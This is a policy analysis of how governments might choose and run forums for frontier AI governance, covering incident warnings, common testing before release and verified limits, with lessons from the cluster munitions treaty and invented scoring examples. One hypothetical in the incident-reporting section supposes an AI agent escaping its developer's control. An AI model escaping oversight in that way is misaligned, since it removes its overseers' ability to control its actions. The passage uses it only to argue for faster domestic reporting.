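| Usable now | The IAEA's database of open sources | A public record of models, data centres and incidents | Money and staff |
| Usable now | Expert assessment, as in the climate panel | Short, frequent reports on published evidence | Fuller disclosure by companies |
| Usable now | Reviews of national authorities, as in ICAO and the FATF | Testing institutes examine one another | Willing institutes |
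| Usable now | Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol | Members update a threshold without new ratification | A group that has agreed on a rule |
| Needs new technical means | The IAEA's material balance | Inspectors compare declared work with a cluster's capacity | Secure meters, network taps and better estimates of chip use |
| Needs new technical means | Detection of undeclared activity | Inspectors look for hidden clusters and divided training runs | Methods that work against a determined state |
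| Needs new technical means | Safety certificates that other countries accept, as in aviation | One country's test counts in another | Tests that reliably show whether a model is safe |
| Depends on a political condition now absent | Compulsory inspections | Inspectors enter American and Chinese data centres | Consent from both governments |
| Depends on a political condition now absent | The Nuclear Suppliers Group's sales conditions | Only countries that supervise developers can buy advanced chips | American support and an accepted certifying body |
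| Depends on a political condition now absent | The Montreal Protocol's trade ban | Members refuse AI trade with outsiders | At least one of the two main powers as a member |
| Depends on a political condition now absent | The FATF's public lists | Listed countries lose business or access | A hold over the United States and China |
| Depends on a political condition now absent | Line-by-line approval by governments | All governments accept common definitions | American willingness to take part in a UN process |

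## Carrying out the move, with a worked choice for three aims

A ministry that has chosen a forum still has to persuade other governments to negotiate there. The organisers of the talks that produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions published their mandate, rules and meeting records, which show how to do this. A ministry can reuse much of the wording for AI, although frontier models are far harder to regulate than one type of weapon.

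### Sponsors and the mandate

Sponsors are the governments that call the first meeting and endorse its result. They can begin with governments that already agree, or include doubtful ones whose consent will matter later. The journal Disarmament Diplomacy describes the sponsors of the cluster munitions treaty as small and medium-sized states, working with the UN, the Red Cross and a coalition of campaign groups.

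The sponsors asked each newcomer to endorse their goal. Under the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Draft Rules of Procedure* (2008), full participation in the final conference was open to "States that have subscribed to the Wellington Declaration", a text from a preparatory meeting. Other governments could come as observers. This condition kept opponents of the goal from voting but left them free to change their position. Swissinfo reported that Japan, Poland and Romania were the only governments at the first meeting, in Oslo in 2007, that did not approve its declaration. Fifteen months later, Japan took part fully in Dublin, while Poland and Romania attended as observers.

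For frontier AI, the condition for entry depends on the aim. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposed choosing a core group by criteria such as a country's AI capabilities and its jurisdiction over leading developers. Those criteria would bring in the United States and China, while a test of commitment like the one in Dublin would currently exclude both. Excluding them suits a club formed to require strict testing, but not one formed to limit development.

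The Oslo Conference on Cluster Munitions' *Declaration* (2007) states most of its mandate in one line: "Conclude by 2008 a legally binding international instrument". It then names the acts the treaty will prohibit and the cities where governments will meet next.

Sponsors also have to choose how much to settle at the start. In the Oslo text, governments promised to ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians" without saying which ones did. Governments that disagreed about particular weapons could therefore sign and argue about the definition later. An AI mandate could likewise commit governments to conclude, by the end of 2028, a binding agreement to warn one another of serious AI incidents within 24 hours of learning about them. Negotiators would still have to define "serious", but the mandate would clearly require them to do more than discuss the issue.

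### The decision rule, the chair and the host

Sponsors should settle the decision rule before delegates start arguing about the text, because once the arguing starts, every delegation will know which rule would help it. The most important question is whether delegates can vote when consensus fails.

The later meetings of the cluster munitions treaty's parties have a workable formula for making decisions. In the version printed by the United Nations (2013), the parties "shall make every effort to reach general agreement" on matters of substance. If they fail, they decide "by a two-thirds majority", while procedural questions need only a simple majority. Under the rules published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the president settles disputes over whether a question is procedural, and the ruling stands unless a majority overturns it. Without such a clause, a delegation could delay a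 meeting by insisting that every procedural question was one of substance.

In Dublin, the draft rules were ready three months before the conference. At the first meeting, delegates adopted the rules and the agenda and elected a president. To limit delay, the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Final Document* (2008) also let any delegation whose presence was challenged "participate provisionally" while the conference's officers considered the objection. In November 2026, by contrast, a dispute over observers' rights kept the autonomous weapons conference from adopting its agenda.

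One government can host the talks and provide the chair, or two governments can split these roles. Ireland did both in Dublin. Its government designated the conference's secretary-general, and delegates elected an Irish ambassador, Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, as president. Having one government in both roles makes it easier to coordinate the staff, the timetable and the negotiations, but it works only if the other governments trust the host.

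O'Ceallaigh's conduct on 28 May 2008, in the second week, shows how much a chair can do. He circulated his own compromise text that morning. In the afternoon, according to the meeting record of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, he reminded delegates that all their governments had endorsed the goal of finishing a treaty that year, and he presented his text as the best balance he could find between their interests. The conference agreed to it that day and formally adopted it two days later. A chair without a deadline in the mandate would have found it harder to discourage further amendments.

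The AI summits have relied even more on their hosts. Velasco and colleagues warned that later hosts might know less about advanced AI than the early ones. They proposed that countries bid to host two years ahead, that the previous, current and next hosts work together, and that a small team stay on from one summit to the next. A committee of leading AI countries would set the agenda on advanced AI. These changes would make it harder for a new host to drop a subject. But a ministry with a draft would then have to persuade the committee, while today it has to persuade only the host.

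### The draft, the observers and the money

Delegates can start from one text or several competing ones. In Dublin, Rule 30 made a draft from January 2008 the "basic proposal for consideration by the Conference". The Wellington meeting had forwarded other governments' proposals with it, so delegates could consider alternatives without having to choose between whole drafts. They normally had to submit new wording in writing by the day before it was discussed.

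A draft AI agreement should put technical matters, such as the definition of an incident, the contact list and the testing method, in separate annexes. If delegates can't agree on testing, they can then still adopt the contact list. This follows Wilkinson and colleagues' advice to prepare modular agreements.

Sponsors should also decide early who may observe. Rule 1 in Dublin listed the Red Cross, several UN bodies and the Cluster Munition Coalition among those that "may attend the Conference as observers", and let Ireland invite others. Delegates therefore did not have to debate each organisation separately. Twenty governments also observed, including Egypt, Turkey and Ukraine. An AI forum could offer the same status to the United States and China if they refused to endorse its goal. It could admit developers to technical sessions, where delegates need to know how long a test takes, and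 close the sessions where governments decide how strict the rule should be.

A single host can pay for the conference, or the participants can share the cost. For the Dublin conference, Ireland appointed the secretariat that translated documents and interpreted speeches. The UN prepared the treaty's official Arabic, Chinese and Russian texts, but the costs were to be "covered by the Government of Ireland". Having one willing host saves months of argument over contributions. However, the host may not pay for poorer delegations to travel, so sponsors should budget for that separately.

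### Entry into force and the link to the old forum

An agreement can enter into force after a set number of ratifications or only when particular states have joined. Article 17 of the cluster munitions treaty ties entry into force to the "thirtieth instrument of ratification, acceptance, approval or accession", regardless of which states have joined.

For frontier AI, the right condition for an agreement to take effect depends on its aim. A notification agreement could start with two states, because the warnings they exchange are useful even if nobody else joins. A club that makes market access conditional on tests should wait until its largest markets have ratified, so that a small country does not face American retaliation alone. An agreement on limits should require ratification by both the United States and China, because neither would want to be bound while its rival was free.

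A new forum can replace the old one, send its results back to it, or work beside it. In Oslo, governments promised to keep addressing cluster munitions "in all relevant fora", so none had to leave the older talks to join. The Dublin conference also asked its president to report the outcome to the UN General Assembly. Such clauses are easy to include and weaken the charge that sponsors are abandoning the UN. An AI forum could also promise to send its definitions to the UN's scientific panel for comment.

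### How moves go wrong

The new forum may produce **a treaty without the states it needs**. An early sign is that these states miss the first meeting or send people who only take notes. Swissinfo reported in 2007 that some key arms makers had stayed away from Oslo, more than a year before the treaty was adopted. Sponsors who notice this should ask again whether the agreement would achieve its purpose without those states.

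**A rival forum** may appear in response. Sponsors should be concerned if an opponent invites the same governments to another meeting on the same subject, or asks its partners not to attend. But a coincidence can look like rivalry. Asia Times quotes Chinese state media and commentators who say that Washington sought AI talks because China had formed partnerships with 28 countries in July 2026. Reuters first reported the planned talks on 21 July, four days after the Shanghai conference where China formed the partnerships. Four days is very little time to arrange a dialogue between two great powers, so the order of events is weak evidence for the claim.

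**The old deadlock can return** if sponsors copy its causes into the new mandate. The signs are a requirement for consensus, no commitment to a binding result, and arguments about procedure in the first week. The mandate on autonomous weapons agreed in November requires consensus and does not commit governments to a binding result. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General had wanted governments to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". These talks stayed in the same convention, but a new forum whose mandate had the same wording would have the same problem.

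**Duplicated work** first appears in small ways, such as two secretariats sending companies similar questionnaires or two groups drafting different definitions of an incident. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) counts 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide as of November 2025. The count doesn't measure how many overlap, but with so many in existence, a ministry should check existing work before it drafts anything. Velasco and colleagues recommend a clear scope to avoid duplication. They want the summits to concentrate on the most capable systems, which broader bodies tend to neglect.

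**Small delegations may drop out.** The signs are that their names disappear from the attendance list, or that one country begins to speak for a whole region because the others have sent nobody. Camelli and de Mooij report that 118 countries are outside the existing international AI initiatives, and that the UN gave its new dialogue no extra money from the regular budget. They suggest regional consultations, written submissions, online access to meetings and explicit targets for balanced participation.

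Regional meetings cost sponsors more than video calls, but the cluster munitions process held six of them outside its main conferences, in places such as Phnom Penh, San José and Livingstone in Zambia. African governments met in Livingstone less than two months before the Dublin conference. Many small states, from Palau to Lesotho, took part in Dublin, though the record of participants does not show how many would have come without the regional meetings.

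### Excluding forums before ranking them

A ministry should start by ruling out every forum that lacks a state the agreement needs or has no usable mandate for the aim. A mandate is usable if the forum can adopt what the ministry wants, even if the result is voluntary. The table applies both tests to the forums available for frontier AI governance and to a new club of states that would set conditions for access to their markets.

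| Forum | Notification by both the United States and China | Common testing before release | Verified limits on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | Exclude: cannot adopt a duty | Exclude: cannot adopt a standard | Exclude: cannot adopt limits |
| UN Security Council | Keep | Exclude: does not develop technical standards | Keep |
| AI summits | Keep | Keep | Exclude: voluntary texts only |
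| Network of AI institutes | Exclude: no China | Keep | Exclude: no China |
| G7 and OECD | Exclude: no China | Keep | Exclude: no China |
| G20 | Keep | Keep | Exclude: cannot adopt binding limits |
| Council of Europe convention | Exclude: no China | Exclude: mostly omits research before release | Exclude: no China |
| WAICO | Exclude: no United States | Exclude for now: may not be in force | Exclude: no United States |
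| US–China dialogue | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| New club without the two powers | Exclude: neither power | Keep | Exclude: neither power |

The China column could change if China joined the testing network or the United States left the G20, so the ministry should repeat the exercise whenever a forum's membership changes.

### Incident notification

The US–China dialogue ranks first because both governments have already agreed to exchange warnings. However, Berkowitz noted that when the White House announced the channel, it was unclear what notifications each side would give.

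The AI summits come next. A government can sign a summit text without waiting for everyone else, so one power's refusal would not stop other countries from exchanging warnings. The G20 ranks lower because any member can block a common text. The Security Council comes last because both powers would have to consent, and a voluntary arrangement would probably have to work first.

A ministry that only wants warnings about American systems does not need China to take part, so it can put the OECD back on its list. The OECD would be the second-best choice, behind a direct agreement with Washington, because it has permanent staff and has already worked on defining AI incidents.

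In any forum, governments can share only what they know. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a Project Syndicate commentary by Lee and Hedlin, argues that governments' lack of information is the more urgent problem. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states have passed reporting laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. The White House accord that leading companies signed in September does not require them to notify regulators and sets no deadline for doing so.

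China has stronger regulatory powers but divides oversight among its internet regulator, its industry ministry and several other bodies. Lee and Hedlin point out that it has no central, specialised AI safety agency with a specific mandate. So an American official with an urgent warning might reach the wrong office, which would then have to find out which one is responsible.

An example with invented times shows why domestic reporting matters more than the phone line. Suppose an American company takes five days to tell its government that an agent has escaped, officials spend six hours checking the report, and the call to Beijing takes ten minutes. A law requiring the company to report within 24 hours would save four days, while a faster line would save a few minutes at most.

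The ministry's draft should therefore require each government to collect reports from its developers by a fixed deadline and to name one office that can be reached at any hour. If the United States refuses to pass a federal reporting law, the draft could start with voluntary promises from the companies. The other governments would then have to accept that a company might not report its most embarrassing incidents.

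### Common testing before release

Testing requires writing a method and getting developers to use it. The network of AI institutes is the best place to write the method because its members already compare tests on the same models. The OECD could help by publishing companies' answers in a common format, but neither body can make a company delay a release.

Such a requirement might come about in three ways. A universal forum could adopt a standard by consensus, a club could make tests a condition of access to its markets, or the United States and China could agree on tests for their own developers. No universal forum has a mandate to adopt such a standard. Camelli and de Mooij want the UN dialogue to develop a common framework for testing frontier models over several years, with shared risk categories and rules on what companies disclose. But they describe the dialogue as a non-negotiating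 format, so governments would first have to give the work to a body that could adopt a framework.

A ministry can compare the routes by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1:

score = chance of adoption × coverage × strength

Coverage here means coverage of frontier development, and strength means how much the rule would require. A strength score of 1 might mean that an independent institute tests every new frontier model and can delay its release, while 0.3 might mean that companies test their own models and publish a summary. All the numbers in the table are invented.

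| Route | Chance of adoption | Coverage | Strength | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal forum, by consensus | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.057 |
| Club with market-access conditions | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.210 |
| US–China agreement | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.108 |

On these numbers, the club scores almost twice as high as the bilateral agreement and nearly four times as high as the universal forum. Its members can agree more easily than 193 governments can, and they can accept a stricter rule.

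The order changes if the club reaches fewer developers. With coverage of 0.1, its score falls to 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.042, the lowest of the three. It beats the US–China agreement only if its coverage is above:

0.108 ÷ (0.6 × 0.7) ≈ 0.26

Above about 0.14 it still beats the universal forum.

Because the score multiplies the three numbers, the club would also lose its lead if its chance of adoption fell by about half, from 0.6 to about 0.31, or if its strength fell from 0.7 to about 0.36. Coverage deserves the most scrutiny because it could plausibly fall by much more than half. The 20 countries that launched the September call for control of frontier models hosted less than 10 per cent of recorded computing performance in 2025. A club with similar members can reach 0.5 coverage only if foreign companies accept its tests to keep selling in those countries.

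That depends heavily on Washington. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* says the Trump administration pressured Anthropic to disable access to two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident. A government that can do this can also press a company to reject foreign tests. Suppose coverage would be 0.5 if Washington tolerated the condition and 0.1 if it didn't. If *q* is the chance that it would, the club's expected coverage is:

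0.5*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*)

This exceeds 0.26 when *q* is above about 0.4. A ministry that thinks Washington would probably forbid compliance should therefore put the bilateral route first, even though it has less influence over that route. Before choosing, it should ask American officials how they would react, and ask developers how much they earn in the proposed club's markets and which tests they already do.

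The three factors are not independent, which is a weakness of the method. If the club invited India and Japan, its coverage might rise from 0.5 to 0.6, but harder negotiations could lower the chance of adoption from 0.6 to 0.45. The score would then fall to 0.45 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.189. A weaker test might be easier to adopt and might reach more companies. The ministry should calculate a score for each realistic version of a deal, because a single set of numbers doesn't show the effect of these choices.

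Strength may also be lower in practice than on paper. The United States spends only about $15 million a year on its main federal testing agency, according to Lee and Hedlin, while Britain's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, and British developers released one. The British institute also tests foreign models, so the budgets don't show spending per model tested, but they suggest that an American agency would struggle to test every important model without more money or help from the companies.

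The US–China route would start from the exchange of testing practices that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described in November, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The route's strength score of 0.4 rests on the generous assumption that the exchange eventually becomes a common requirement. Otherwise, the two governments could learn from each other's methods for years while their developers kept releasing models on their own terms.

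### Verified limits on development

Only the US–China dialogue and the Security Council pass the first test for limits, and the dialogue ranks first because either power can veto a Council resolution. The Council could later extend an agreed limit to other countries.

A high rank does not mean an agreement is likely. The Chinese state outlet Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi, meeting Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. These statements do not commit China to accept inspectors or slow its developers. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries had objected.

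The dispute matters for verification because inspectors would need detailed information about data centres. Chinese officials might suspect that the same information would help Washington design its next export controls. American officials would have a similar concern if inspections revealed how their companies trained models. Negotiators could promise not to use inspection data for trade restrictions, but each government would have to trust the other to keep that promise.

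The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told the newspaper that farm trade would be easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and might build trust. If a ministry urged the two governments to put limits on frontier AI at the top of the agenda for Miami, it would be asking them to start with one of their hardest disputes.

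The ministry can do more useful work outside the dialogue. It could pay for trials in which inspectors check agreed claims about commercial models, and prepare a short draft that either power could propose. The draft should specify which training runs count, who inspects them and what happens after an ambiguous result. It should also state what the other countries offer in return, because the two powers otherwise have little reason to accept outside inspectors.

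A treaty conference without the United States and China would be a poor use of the same money. A conference would be more worthwhile if either country changed its position and wanted other countries to help pressure its rival.

### When to use several forums at once

Working in several forums makes sense when each has a different task and a failure in one would leave the others useful. A ministry could use the network of institutes to write tests, a club to impose them and the US–China dialogue to improve incident warnings. The forums would need a few common terms. Before the September talks, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group expected Washington and Beijing to start by defining basic terms such as "frontier model", the Washington Examiner reported. If they agree on a definition, the other forums should adopt it unless they have a strong reason not to.

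Taking the same testing proposal to two forums is harder to justify. On the invented figures, the club has a 0.6 chance of adopting a rule and the US–China dialogue a 0.3 chance. If the two outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be:

1 − (0.4 × 0.7) = 0.72

But sponsors have limited staff. If splitting their effort lowered the club's chance to 0.45, the combined chance would be about 0.62, barely above the 0.6 for the club alone. Two forums might also adopt tests that give conflicting results for the same model.

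The 2027 calendar will strain small ministries. The UN dialogue meets in New York, the AI summit is in Geneva in June, and Britain will hold G20 meetings throughout the year. Velasco and colleagues suggest aligning the summits' timetable with the UN's and sharing information between them. Sponsors that want small countries to take part in more than one forum could go further and hold technical sessions in the same city in the same week. A country that can send only one expert could then attend both without paying for a second trip.
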